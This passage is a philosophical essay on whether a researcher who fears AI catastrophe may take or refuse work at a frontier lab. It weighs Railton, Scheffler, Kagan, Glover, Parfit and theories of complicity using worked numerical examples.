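Applied to jobs, Railton's argument suggests that a researcher might do best to develop a disposition to refuse dangerous work, even though some dangerous jobs would be worth taking. That depends on how well she can judge which ones are.

Suppose she will receive ten offers of dangerous work over her career, and the offers are independent, so taking one doesn't stop her from taking another. Accepting would make things better by 5 units in four cases and worse by 5 units in the other six (these numbers are invented), but she can't tell for certain which are which.

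| How she decides | Good offers accepted | Bad offers accepted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 4 | 6 | −10 |
| Judges each offer, badly | 4 | 5 | −5 |
| Judges each offer, fairly well | 4 | 2 | +10 |

If she takes all four good offers, she gains 20 units, and she loses 5 for every bad offer she accepts. If she accepts four bad ones, she breaks even. So a disposition to refuse does better than judging each offer only if she would accept more than four of the six bad offers, which means she can hardly tell good offers from bad. On these numbers, a moderately careful person should judge each offer separately.

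The mix of offers matters as much as her judgement, though. If only one offer in ten is good, she has to turn down all nine bad ones to do better than refusing everything. If she accepts the good one and two bad ones, she ends up at −5, even though she has judged eight of the ten offers correctly. 80,000 Hours thinks that the vast majority of jobs at frontier labs mainly make the company more successful. If that is roughly right, and such work does harm, a firm refusal makes far more sense for capabilities posts than it did under the first set of numbers.

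Railton notes that counting right decisions settles the matter only when the same amount is at stake each time. In the first mix, the fairly good judge accepts two bad offers. If one of them does 50 units of harm instead of 5, her total falls from +10 to −35. She has still decided correctly eight times out of ten, while someone who refuses everything is right only six times but scores 0. Anyone who fears catastrophe should expect her worst mistakes to do much more harm than her ordinary ones. But if one good offer is worth 50 units, even the bad judge ends up at +40, and refusing everything would be a serious mistake.

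She could also adopt a narrower disposition and refuse every capabilities post but accept every safety post. Suppose three of the four good offers and one of the six bad ones are safety posts. She then scores 15 − 5 = +10, as much as she would by judging offers fairly well, without having to judge each offer's effects. But she does have to recognise which posts are safety posts, and a lab may describe capabilities work as safety work.

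A rule of thumb can protect people from their own bad judgement as well as save them time. Williams argued that it mainly saves time, so once you have noticed that breaking it would do more good, you have already used the time and there is no point in keeping to it. But the bad judge in the table thinks that all nine offers she accepts are good, when only four are. If she knew this about herself, she would have reason to refuse even an offer that looked like an obvious exception. She probably doesn't know it, though, and we would need evidence to know how far people misjudge offers that suit them.

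### George's integrity and his habits

Most of Railton's examples of harmful calculation don't apply to George, because he isn't in much of a hurry and a career in weapons research isn't a trivial matter. Railton recommends spending more time on important decisions, so a sophisticated consequentialist who received George's offer would normally work out the consequences.

George might still refuse the job as a consequentialist, for two reasons. He might distrust his own judgement when his family needs the money, as Hare would advise. Or he might be like Juan, with a hatred of chemical weapons that does a great deal of good over his life and that he can't switch off for one occasion. Someone who could calmly take the job might have to care less about weapons in general. The rival's temperament then no longer settles what George does, which removes one of the strangest features of the utilitarian's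 advice.

If George refuses for the second reason, I would call what Railton preserves more than a habit.

George would refuse because of what the weapons do to people, and he would sincerely give the older chemist that reason. A habit, like always locking the door, needn't express anything he cares about.

But Railton can't give George everything Williams wanted for him. If accepting the job really would do more good, Railton has to say that George acts wrongly when he refuses, just as Juan does when he visits Linda. Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is itself wrong in George's case. The justification for George's conviction also still depends on its results, though now over a lifetime. If zealous rivals were waiting for most of the jobs he turned down, he might have to conclude that he should never have become a man who refuses them.

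Railton would probably not regard this as a defect. He thinks people lose some autonomy if they never question their deepest projects, which they often pick up when young from their family or class. That is a fair point, but George could question his conviction by asking whether chemical weapons are as bad as he believes, without having to ask whether holding it has good consequences.

Railton's condition is easy to accept for a researcher committed to reducing the risk from AI, since she already wants her work judged by its effect on that risk. It is much harder to accept for a researcher committed to not building dangerous AI. Railton can tell her that she may be right to be the kind of person who refuses, but he must also tell her that refusing is wrong whenever it does less good.

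In a long footnote, Railton also concedes that sometimes a person couldn't do the right thing without devastating herself, because it would mean going against someone or something she can't betray. He says it may then be reasonable, from her own standpoint, not to do it. She would still be acting wrongly, though perhaps no one should blame her. If George's opposition to chemical weapons goes that deep, Railton could agree that he has good reason to refuse the job, but not that morality permits him to.

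## Declining a job that would do more good

Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) sets out a theory under which morality can permit George to refuse even if taking the job would do more good. Under it, you may always do whatever has the best outcome, but you don't have to when that would require too great a sacrifice from you. The researcher could then admit that accepting the lab's offer would do more good, and still decline with a clear conscience.

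### Demandingness and the hybrid theory

Consequentialism sets no limit on how much a person must sacrifice. If you would do more good by giving away most of your salary than by spending it, consequentialism requires you to give it away. Most people would admire someone who did this but wouldn't think she had to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, some philosophers think a reasonable morality can't demand too much.

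Scheffler connects this complaint with Williams's. If Williams only means that George might have to give up his deepest projects when things get bad enough, his objection applies to nearly every moral theory except egoism. Scheffler thinks the real trouble is that a consequentialist must devote energy to her projects in strict proportion to their impartial value, although nobody comes to care about things that way. This is a problem whether a zealous rival or an earthquake forces her to give up her projects, so Scheffler puts less weight than Williams does on what other people do.

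His remedy is an agent-centred prerogative, which permits you to give your own interests more weight than other people's, up to some multiple M. You may do what you prefer, even if another act would have a better outcome overall, as long as the loss to others is no more than M times what you would lose by doing the better act. This must hold for every better act open to you.

Scheffler rejects the simpler idea that people should do the most good half the time and whatever they like the other half. Each person would then be a perfect consequentialist on some days and a perfect egoist on others, with no limits on what they could do on their egoist days.

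Scheffler allows you to give your own costs extra weight, but he doesn't require it. Kagan shows why this matters in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), where he criticises Thomas Nagel, who thinks that reasons arising from a person's own projects can outweigh reasons to promote the general good. If they did, Kagan says, someone who gave up her projects to help others would be ignoring the stronger reasons. Yet we usually think she may make the sacrifice, and we often admire her for it. Scheffler can agree, because on his view she may choose not to give her own costs extra weight.

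Scheffler calls his theory a hybrid because it has a prerogative but no agent-centred restrictions, which would forbid certain acts even when they had the best outcome. He therefore concedes to consequentialists that doing the most good is never wrong. He thinks the plausibility of this idea explains why utilitarianism is still with us, although Williams predicted in 1973 that we would soon hear no more of it.

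The concession awkwardly implies that other people may sometimes force you to make a sacrifice you had a right to refuse, if forcing you has the best outcome. Scheffler points out that force usually does a lot of harm itself. But the older chemist could permissibly lie to get George into the laboratory if the lie really had the best results.

### The researcher's sum

Suppose a researcher would prefer a quiet job outside AI to a safety post at a lab. Taking the safety post would leave her 3 units worse off and do 200 units more good for others. (These numbers are invented and, unlike the earlier estimate of D, separate her own losses from others' gains.) A consequentialist would tell her to accept. If M is 100, her loss counts as 300, more than 200, so she may decline, but if M is 50, it counts as only 150, so she must accept.

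Scheffler doesn't say how large the multiplier M should be. A multiplier of 100 sounds selfish, but commonly held beliefs may imply a larger one. Kagan says most of us believe we don't have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If losing the money would make you 1 unit worse off and dying would make the stranger 500 units worse off, M has to be at least 500 for that belief to be right.

Being allowed to turn down the lab doesn't mean the researcher may take the quiet job. Suppose a government institute also wants her, and by working there she would lose 1 unit and do 150 units of good. With M at 100, she can't justify choosing the quiet job over the institute, because her loss of 1 unit counts as only 100, which is less than 150. But she can justify choosing the institute over the lab. She would do 50 more units of good at the lab, but she would also lose 2 more units, which count as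 200. So she may work at either the institute or the lab, but not take the quiet job.

The prerogative also applies only if accepting would be a sacrifice for her. Frontier labs pay well and their work is interesting, so it may not be one. If she would be better off overall at the lab, she has no loss to multiply and must accept whenever accepting would do the most good.

### Why anyone should get extra weight

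Scheffler's argument for the prerogative starts from the fact that each person has her own point of view, from which her projects matter more than they would to an impartial observer. He thinks a moral theory could reasonably respond to this either by telling everyone to help as many people as possible carry out their projects, as a sophisticated consequentialist would, or by freeing each person from having to be impartial all the time. He claims only that the prerogative has a good rationale, not that he has refuted consequentialism.

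Kagan objects that this describes how people are motivated without explaining why morality should allow for it. If the mere fact that people favour themselves were a reason to let them do so, it would support complete egoism. He suggests that a better argument might start from the value of commitments and close relationships, but he isn't sure anyone could make it work. If nobody can, he says, we may have to face the possibility that consequentialism is right and our feeling that it demands too much is wrong.

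Kagan is right that Scheffler's argument is thin. But consequentialists also need to explain why the impartial standpoint should settle everything, as Scheffler argues in the preface to his revised edition.

### Kagan's rich uncle

Kagan's more damaging objection is that the formula compares losses regardless of who causes them. He argues that if M is large enough to let you keep $10,000 instead of saving a stranger, it is also large enough to let you kill your rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

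The researcher could use the same reasoning to take a harmful job. Suppose taking a well-paid capabilities post would leave her 3 units better off than turning it down. With M at 100, she may then accept even if she does 300 units of harm to others. If someone else would certainly take the post, only the difference between the harm she would do and the harm they would do counts, so if they would do 1,000 units, she may do 1,300.

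Scheffler replied in a 1992 essay, *Prerogatives Without Restrictions*, which he later added to the book. He says Kagan wrongly measures what a person sacrifices by the money involved. A man who gets $10,000 by murdering his uncle also suffers horror and shame and risks prison, so he is probably worse off than if he hadn't done it. Giving up money you already have also tends to hurt more than missing out on the same amount.

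This is a good reply about murder, but it doesn't help much with the capabilities post, which is legal and respectable. If the post's main hidden drawback is guilt, as it might be, then a researcher who would feel no guilt is allowed to take it, but one who would feel very guilty is not. Scheffler sees the same problem with killing, where his theory seems to "reward psychopathy". He answers that a murder might be bad for the murderer even if he had no qualms. He adds that life would be terrible for everybody if people routinely killed one another to advance their own projects. But as he admits, no single murder has that effect, so a theory that judges acts one at a time can't easily take it into account.

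### Keeping harm out of the permission

Scheffler also suggests changing the prerogative so that you may favour your own interests only if doing so harms no one. You could still do harm when that would have the best outcome. This "no-harm" version forbids you to kill your uncle for his money, and it forbids the researcher to take a harmful post if something else she could do would have a better outcome.

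Scheffler had used this version in his doctoral dissertation but gave it up because he thought any argument for it would also show that harming people is wrong when it does the most good. He later changed his mind, arguing that rules against harming people are easier to teach and obey than requirements to prevent harm. This is a reason to forbid people to harm others for their own benefit, but not to forbid harm that does the most good. He doesn't insist that this argument succeeds, only that someone could consistently accept it.

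Surprisingly, the no-harm version can forbid George to take the laboratory job while allowing him to stay at home, even though taking the job would do more good. Suppose he could also campaign full-time against chemical weapons, which would do more good than keeping his rival out of the laboratory but would ruin his family. He may campaign, since that has the best outcome, and if M is large enough, he may stay at home instead. But he may not take the job, because he would be doing harm without getting the best result. Scheffler accepts the same verdict about an imaginary man called Edward. In Williams's story George has no such third choice, so the no-harm version lets him take the job.

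Another remedy would be to use a lower multiplier for harm that a person does herself. If the researcher used 100 for harm she fails to prevent and 2 for harm she does, a gain of 3 units would justify doing at most 6 units of harm. If the lower multiplier were 1, she would have to gain at least as much as others lost, so she would have no special permission to do harm.

A lower multiplier is more flexible than a ban, which is an advantage because almost everyone does a little harm in ordinary life, for example by driving to work. But the multiplier relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which is disputed in some cases. The researcher would also have to decide which harm to count. If she would do 12 units of harm in a capabilities post and her replacement would do 10, the difference of 2 is within her limit of 6, but the full 12 is not. The case of Franz and Hans suggests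 that she should count the full 12.

### When the stakes are a catastrophe

Scheffler leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, however much other people stand to lose. He also writes as if people knew the outcomes of their acts, though he notes that most consequentialists go by expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Both points matter to a researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone.

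Suppose taking the lab job would be a tenth as bad for her as losing her life. If M is 100, her loss counts as much as 10 lives. About 8 billion people are alive, so she may decline only if accepting would lower the chance of everyone dying by no more than 1 in 800 million.

| How much accepting lowers the risk | Expected lives saved | Smallest M that lets her decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 800 million | 10 | 100 |
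| 1 in 20 million | 400 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 80,000 |

She has to count only the difference she makes by accepting, not everything she would achieve in the post. In the earlier estimate for a safety post, that difference was 0.5 units out of 10. At the same ratio, if her work would lower the risk by 1 in a million, her accepting would lower it by 1 in 20 million. Even then, M would have to be 4,000.

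No multiplier seems right for both ordinary life and catastrophes. With a multiplier of 80,000, Scheffler's original version would let her cause harm equal to 8,000 deaths to spare herself the same sacrifice. With a multiplier of 100, she would have to give up her life to lower the risk by anything more than 1 in 80 million, which hardly anyone would accept. A cap on the sacrifices morality can require would avoid that result, but it would have to be fairly high and probably wouldn't excuse her from a few years of disagreeable work.

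*A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (Mulgan, 1997) proposes a prerogative that doesn't keep costs and benefits in a fixed proportion. Such a theory could let the required sacrifice rise more slowly than the stakes. The researcher might then still be permitted to decline the job at higher stakes, but it would be strange if a few unpleasant years could outweigh any number of lives.

She could decide to ignore very small chances altogether. But if an engineer at a nuclear power station found a fault with a 1 in a million chance of destroying a city, we would expect her to fix it, even if that took several miserable weeks.

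A better reason for the researcher to doubt her sum is that she may not know whether she would lower the risk or raise it. Suppose she has a 1 in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 0.9 in a million chance of causing it. Accepting then saves 800 lives in expectation. If the chance of causing it is really 1.1 in a million, accepting leads to 800 more deaths in expectation, and a consequentialist would tell her to decline. Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely. If she can't tell which is larger, she doesn't need a prerogative to turn the job down. But if she has good evidence that she would lower the risk, even slightly, a prerogative of any ordinary size won't excuse her for declining.

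### Whether George may accept

George's stakes are smaller, so the prerogative can permit him to refuse. On the earlier figures, and leaving his family aside, his refusal makes things 5 units worse for other people. With M at 100, he may refuse if taking the job would make him as little as 0.05 units worse off. The job would bring him a salary, so the loss must come from acting against his conviction. Scheffler would presumably count this loss, because he wants to protect people's commitments as well as their comfort.

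But this still treats George's conviction as part of the calculation, only with more weight. If therapy left him content with the work, taking the job would no longer burden him, and he would lose his permission to refuse.

On Scheffler's theory, George may also accept the job, because accepting has the best outcome. Williams thought the utilitarian was wrong to say that George should take it. If he meant only that George doesn't have to, Scheffler agrees with him. But Williams seems to have meant that George would be making a mistake if he took the job, and Scheffler can't say that about any act with the best outcome. His theory implies that George would be doing more than his duty by working on the weapons, like someone who gives her savings to charity, and it is hard to imagine Williams admiring him for that.

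Someone who wants to argue that accepting would be wrong could add a restriction against weapons work. Scheffler finds such restrictions puzzling because they can forbid a person to do something objectionable even when doing it would lead to fewer equally objectionable acts overall. A general restriction against doing harm might also forbid Jim to shoot, though Williams thinks he probably should. Williams's own reason for his verdict on George is more personal than a restriction, and might not apply to a chemist who had never thought much about weapons.

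A researcher who wants to turn down a useful safety post because she would hate the work may need only a moral permission to decline. But a researcher committed to not building dangerous AI thinks it would be wrong to take a capabilities post, and probably wrong for her colleagues too. She doesn't see the post as a good deed she is free to skip. To defend her view, she has to explain why taking part is wrong even when the outcome would be worse without her.

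## Judging complicity when you make no difference

One possible explanation is complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong by taking part in it or assisting it, whether or not you change the result. If the lab is doing something wrong and the researcher would be complicit in it, she can't clear herself by saying that someone else would have taken the job. But philosophers disagree about whether anyone can share the blame for something that would have happened anyway, and some suspect that people who worry about complicity are mostly worried about themselves.

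### Glover's weapons scientist

In his essay on self-indulgence, Williams was answering remarks about a "possessive attitude" to virtue that Jonathan Glover made in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In that paper, Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, truthfully, that if he doesn't do it, someone else will. Glover points out that if this is a good excuse, it covers almost any wicked job, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer. Most of us wouldn't accept the excuse from a torturer, but Glover thinks it is very hard to refute if you judge acts by their outcomes.

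People also excuse themselves by saying that their own act makes only a tiny difference. Glover answers with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they want to do it again, but some have scruples. Each bowl contains a hundred beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager.

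Glover thinks each bandit has done as much harm as before. Under his principle of divisibility, if a hundred acts together do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) calculates each bandit's share as a hundred beans, or one lunch. A lab employee who says she is only one of many engineers is in the bandits' position. But divisibility doesn't answer the weapons scientist's argument, because the total harm won't fall if he refuses.

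Glover answers the scientist mainly by appealing to side effects. The scientist could look for more useful research, while the other applicants probably don't choose their work for its social value. If he refuses on principle, he may make weapons work slightly less respectable, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works as slowly as he can without losing it, he will be living a lie for much of the day, and the habit may spread. But Glover admits that side effects won't always settle the matter. He describes a scientist much like George, with no influence, a large family to support and hardly any chance of another job.

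Many people would say the scientist should refuse even then. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person could let the lie come into the world, but "not through me". Someone who accepts this principle can agree with a consequentialist about which outcomes are bad and still refuse to be the one who brings them about.

Glover rejects the principle because the person who refuses keeps his hands clean while others suffer as a result. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. She once gave a beggar an onion, so an angel tries to pull her out with it. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

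Glover also thinks we confuse admiring people with approving of what they do. If Jim refused to shoot because he couldn't bring himself to do it, Glover would see a splendid trait that had too strong a hold on him. If Jim said that an article by Bernard Williams had convinced him to preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives, Glover would tell him about the onion.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

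In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tried to show how an act can be wrong even though it makes no difference by itself. In his example, a thousand torturers each used to turn a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to a different victim. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but by the end of the day each victim was in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

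Each torturer is obviously still acting wrongly. Parfit believed that pain can get worse by amounts too small to notice, and that each torturer therefore adds a little to a thousand people's pain. But many people deny this, so he preferred to say that each torturer acts wrongly because his act is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

This also covers a case where one act really changes nothing. In Parfit's example, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each man can truthfully say that Parfit would have died anyway, but together they killed him. To exclude bystanders, Parfit says that the responsible group is the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. He would also have survived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but the smallest group doesn't include Astaire.

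If a lab's staff together endanger the world, each of them seems to belong to a group that does harm together, however little her own work matters. A waiting replacement is harder to fit into such a group, because both gunmen fire, whereas George's rival never works on the weapons if George takes the job. Parfit also excuses some people whose acts make things better overall. Suppose X has poisoned Parfit, who will die painfully in a few minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only in a way that kills Parfit immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks that Y should do it and that X alone has harmed him. If George really would slow the research down, he may be more like Y than like the torturers.

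Parfit later abandoned his appeal to sets of acts. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from March 1988, he says that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame, so we should ask what each person had reason to believe. If it was a coincidence that both gunmen fired, each expected to kill the victim and is as guilty as a murderer. If they planned it together, each made it more likely that the other would shoot. If they had no plan but each was certain that the other would fire, their guilt depends on why they fired. They may have been obeying orders, for example, or each may have wanted to spare the other from being the only killer.

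Parfit also imagines a torturer's nephew who visits on a holiday, when nobody else is at work, and presses the button for fun after lightning has already turned the switches halfway. Parfit thinks the nephew acts wrongly, and that it can't matter whether lightning or other torturers turned the switches first. If he is right, being part of a group adds nothing to the wrongness of each act. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argues that even Parfit's original point was not about the value of merely taking part. Anyone who thinks that taking part matters in itself therefore needs a different argument.

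### Kutz and the bombing of Dresden

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, discusses this problem in his book *Complicity* (2000). His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which he regards as inhumane and strategically worthless. About 8,000 airmen took part, and no ordinary crewman made a difference to the result. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, almost none of the airmen is responsible for the firestorm.

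Under Kutz's complicity principle, you are accountable for what others do when you intentionally take part in the wrong they do. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, quotes him as adding that this holds "independently of the actual difference I make". For example, an airman's intention to do his part in a bombing raid connects him to the firestorm it causes. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), the online version of a chapter of his book, Kutz treats this intention as a threshold for accountability, which suggests that how much each person has to answer for is a separate question.

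The principle seems right about the airmen, but it may put too much weight on intention. Suppose one plane's bomb doors jammed and it dropped nothing. Its crew intended to take part as much as the other crews did, so Kutz would apparently hold them accountable for the firestorm. It seems more accurate to say that they tried to take part in it.

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, holds that complicity requires a causal contribution. He too begins with Solzhenitsyn, and asks how a wrong could come into the world through me if I did nothing to bring it about. On his account, accomplices affect the world through what the main wrongdoers do.

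This disagreement matters less to a capabilities researcher than it may seem to. Like Franz, a researcher who trains a dangerous model helps to cause the harm it does, even if someone else would have done the same. Kutz would call her complicit, and so could Gardner, unless he requires that the harm would not have happened without her. The only people they clearly disagree about are those like the crew with the jammed doors, who contributed nothing to the harm.

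Gardner's view creates a different problem for anyone who refuses, because he thinks failing to prevent someone else's wrong can sometimes make you an accomplice to it. Usually it doesn't, because people are better placed to avoid doing wrong themselves than to stop others. But the older chemist has offered George an unusually good way to obstruct his rival, so George might be complicit if he refuses.

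### Lepora and Goodin's factors

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin consider how much blame different kinds of involvement in wrongdoing deserve. They argue that contributing to someone else's wrong is wrong in itself but can still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. For example, an aid agency might have to supply a warlord to feed people who would otherwise starve.

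Lepora and Goodin's *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short summary of the book, agrees with Gardner that complicity requires at least a potential causal contribution. It also separates accomplices from co-principals, who carry out the wrong together and each bear full responsibility for it.

For accomplices, Lepora and Goodin's book makes blame depend on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the person is for helping, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. She is responsible only if she acts voluntarily and knows, or could and should have known, both that she is contributing and that what she contributes to is wrong. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to their framework, gives the formula as:

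**blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)**

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but he didn't act voluntarily, so his responsibility is zero and so is his blame. Someone who doesn't share the robbers' purpose can still be to blame if she knowingly helps them. (The second product leaves out badness, so sharing the purpose of a petty thief would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's. That can't be quite right.)

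Suppose we give each factor an invented score from 0 to 1. George's poverty puts some pressure on him, so his responsibility is 0.8. The badness of the weapons programme is 1, his reluctant contribution is 0.4, and he doesn't share the programme's purpose, so that score is 0. His blame is 0.8 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.32. His rival scores 1 on everything, so his blame is (1 × 1 × 1) + 1 = 2, with the added 1 for sharing the programme's purpose. If George refuses, his complicity score is 0, although more weapons research gets done than if he took the job.

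So the formula can't settle what George should do. To decide that, Lepora and Goodin would compare how bad his complicity is with how bad his alternatives are. If he takes the job because his rival is much worse, they could say that he does the right thing overall but also does something wrong. They prefer this to saying that his pure intentions keep him from doing anything wrong.

They also account for people who could be replaced. A contribution is essential if the wrong could not realistically have happened without it. It is potentially essential if the wrong might have come about in a way that required it. Someone who smuggles a rifle to an assassin is essential to the murder, while a back-up assassin is potentially essential because the first one might have missed. A researcher with a willing replacement isn't essential, but she is potentially essential if the replacement might turn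 the job down. The fact that someone else would have done it therefore reduces her blame but seldom removes it.

### Whether this is only about clean hands

Glover's objection applies to all these theories. If the outcome is the same whether or not you take part, refusing seems to help only you. And if refusing makes the outcome worse for other people, you are putting your own record ahead of their interests.

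If the replacement would do exactly the same harm, refusing makes outsiders no worse off, except for the loss of any good the replacement would otherwise have done elsewhere. A researcher who refuses in that position isn't putting their own virtue ahead of other people's welfare. Glover's complaint applies much more strongly to George, because his rival would probably do more harm.

Levine replies by imagining a Dresden airman who says that he had no effect on the number of deaths and so doesn't care what happened. We would think there was something morally wrong with this man because he was indifferent to the people his group killed. So a sense of complicity can be concern for the victims. Glover could accept this but say that our judgement is about the airman's character and doesn't show that he should have refused to fly.

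Gardner explains how someone can take special responsibility for her own acts without thinking they matter more than other people's. Only I can keep my promise, but everyone may have as much reason as I do to care whether I keep it. In the same way, a researcher can say that her part in a dangerous project is hers to justify and still care just as much about what her replacement would do. Gardner thinks if kidnappers will torture a hundred people unless you torture one, you would be justified in doing so. You would still owe a justification, as the kidnappers would for what they did.

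The clean-hands objection works against someone who thinks nothing can outweigh complicity. Lepora and Goodin avoid it because they let a large enough benefit outweigh the wrong of contributing, though they don't say how large. On their view, that wrong could still decide close cases. Suppose a researcher estimates that she would make things better by only 0.5 units in a capabilities post, where she would be building the dangerous systems herself. She might reasonably think that benefit is too small to outweigh the wrong of contributing.

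### Three employees of one lab

Suppose a lab wrongs people by exposing them to a risk of catastrophe without their consent. The lab employs a capabilities researcher, a safety researcher and a payroll clerk. The badness of the wrong is the same for all three, because it depends on what the lab does.

The capabilities researcher knows that she contributes, since her job is to make models more capable. If she fears catastrophe, she also knows what is wrong with contributing. The safety researcher may know just as much about the danger but be unsure whether she adds to it, because better safety work may help the lab release its models sooner. The clerk may never have thought about whether the lab's work is dangerous or whether she contributes to it. But several labs say publicly that they want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so she could easily find out that people take the danger seriously.

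All three probably act voluntarily. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* describes an engineer who will lose her job unless she helps build an oppressive system, and counts her as complicit. A researcher with other good offers is under less pressure than she is to keep a frontier lab's salary. The clerk could do the same job at a hospital, so she may be freer to leave than a safety researcher whose speciality only a few organisations need. Someone with few other prospects, like George, is less responsible for staying.

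They differ most in what they contribute. The capabilities researcher is causally close to the harm, and a discovery is hard to undo once other people have learned it. She may even be a co-principal. The online guide treats someone who improves a facial-recognition algorithm as a contributor to whatever others later do with it, but treats consultants who install a tracking system for an oppressive government as joint wrongdoers. A researcher who designs and trains the lab's own dangerous model seems more like the consultants, and a junior engineer following someone else's plan is probably an accomplice.

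The safety researcher contributes nothing to the wrong if she only finds dangers and gets them fixed, but she contributes something if the lab couldn't release a risky model without her. The formula has no negative scores, so the harm she prevents counts in her favor only afterwards, when she compares her complicity with the alternatives. The clerk's contribution is remote, and the lab could replace her within weeks. A fundraiser is also support staff, but one who brings in the money for a huge training run may contribute more than many engineers.

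Shared purpose is the hardest factor to apply, because nobody at the lab wants a catastrophe. If the relevant purpose is causing harm, none of the three employees shares it. If it is building more powerful systems despite the danger, the capabilities researcher probably shares it, the safety researcher may share some of it, and the clerk may just want to be paid. A clerk who strongly wants superintelligence would share more of that purpose than a capabilities researcher who has come to dislike her job.

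| Factor | Capabilities researcher | Safety researcher | Payroll clerk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Badness of the wrong | Same | Same | Same |
| Knowledge | Full, if she fears catastrophe | Full about the danger, less about her own effect | Little, but she could find out |
| Voluntariness | High | High | High, unless she has few other prospects |
| Contribution | Direct and hard to undo | Small or none, unless she helps release risky models | Remote and easy to replace |
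| Shared purpose | Some, if the purpose is more powerful AI | Little | Usually none |

If we set badness at 1, we might give the capabilities researcher 0.9 for responsibility and 0.5 for contribution, the safety researcher 0.9 and 0.1, and the clerk 0.6 and 0.01. If none of them shares a wrongful purpose, their blame comes to 0.45, 0.09 and 0.006. But if the capabilities researcher scores 0.5 for shared purpose, her blame doubles to 0.9. These numbers are guesses, but they show how much blame can depend on which purpose we mean.

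Kutz would distinguish less sharply between the three. All of them intend to do their part in running the company, so all may be accountable for what it does. That seems harsh on the clerk, unless doing the payroll doesn't count as taking part in training models.

### Whether the lab is doing anything wrong

If the lab isn't wronging anybody, none of the three is complicit, however much they contribute. So the researcher first has to ask whether it is wrong to impose a risk of catastrophe on people who haven't consented.

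We all impose small risks on strangers without asking them. A driver might kill a pedestrian, but we let people drive because the risk from each trip is low, almost everyone benefits from the roads, and public rules limit what drivers may do. A lab could say that its products will benefit almost everyone too, but the researcher fears that AI could kill everyone. Nobody can opt out of that risk, and the labs wrote many of their safety rules themselves. Even a small risk adds up if the lab takes it again with every new model. Parfit points out that if each of many reactor components had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on any given day, we wouldn't have to wait long for one.

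Expected benefits may not justify putting people at risk without their consent. A surgeon must not operate on a competent adult who has refused, even if the operation would probably do him good. But if everyone at risk had to agree first, nobody could build a dam or a nuclear power station. Perhaps elected governments can accept some risks for their citizens, though it isn't obvious that they can do so for people in other countries.

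The lab may reply that it is reducing the risk, because less careful companies are building similar systems and people are safer with a responsible company among the leaders. If this is true, the lab's existence makes people less likely to die, and it is hard to see what they could complain about.

But the lab is using the older chemist's argument on behalf of a whole company. The lab lowers the risk compared with a world in which only its rivals build AI, and may raise it compared with a world in which nobody does. Worse companies can't by themselves excuse the lab, any more than Hans's existence excused Franz. If the lab prevents more harm than it causes, its conduct may be justified as the lesser evil. But when Carlsmith joined Anthropic, even he wasn't certain that it met this condition, and an outsider has less information.

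Several labs could also make this argument at once, and each could be right about what would happen if it stopped alone. In his 1988 draft, Parfit describes a group whose members each do the best they can, given what the others are doing, though together they could have done much better. He allows that such a group acts wrongly even though none of its members does.

The researcher's opinion of the lab also affects how much blame she would deserve. If a colleague has looked into the question honestly and wrongly concluded that the lab lowers the risk, Lepora and Goodin would blame him little or not at all, because he didn't know that he was contributing to a wrong and perhaps couldn't have known. A researcher who joins believing that the lab is making catastrophe more likely can't offer that excuse, even if she does the same work.

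## Asking what happens if everyone reasons this way

Parfit's group goes wrong even though each member does her best, because each treats the others' behaviour as settled. People often answer this reasoning by asking, "What if everyone did that?", and philosophers have turned the question into several tests. The researcher can apply these tests to her friend's argument, but the result depends heavily on how she words the argument.

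### The excuse as a maxim

Kant's test applies to maxims, the principles people act on, including the circumstances in which they would act on them. Kant held that you may act on a maxim only if you could also will that everybody follow it as a universal law. In one of his examples, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. If everyone who needed money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't borrow anything by making one.

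As a maxim, the replaceability excuse might read, "I will do harmful work when someone else would do it anyway." If two chemists who dislike weapons follow this maxim, and each expects the other to accept, each has the excuse and either will take the job. The more people follow the maxim, the more often the excuse is true, so it doesn't undermine itself in the way the false promise does.

But Kant also asks whether you could will to live in a world where everyone followed your maxim, even if such a world is possible. The excuse does fail this test, because people in that world could keep taking harmful jobs even if nobody wanted the work done. The researcher might be among the victims, and she can hardly will that.

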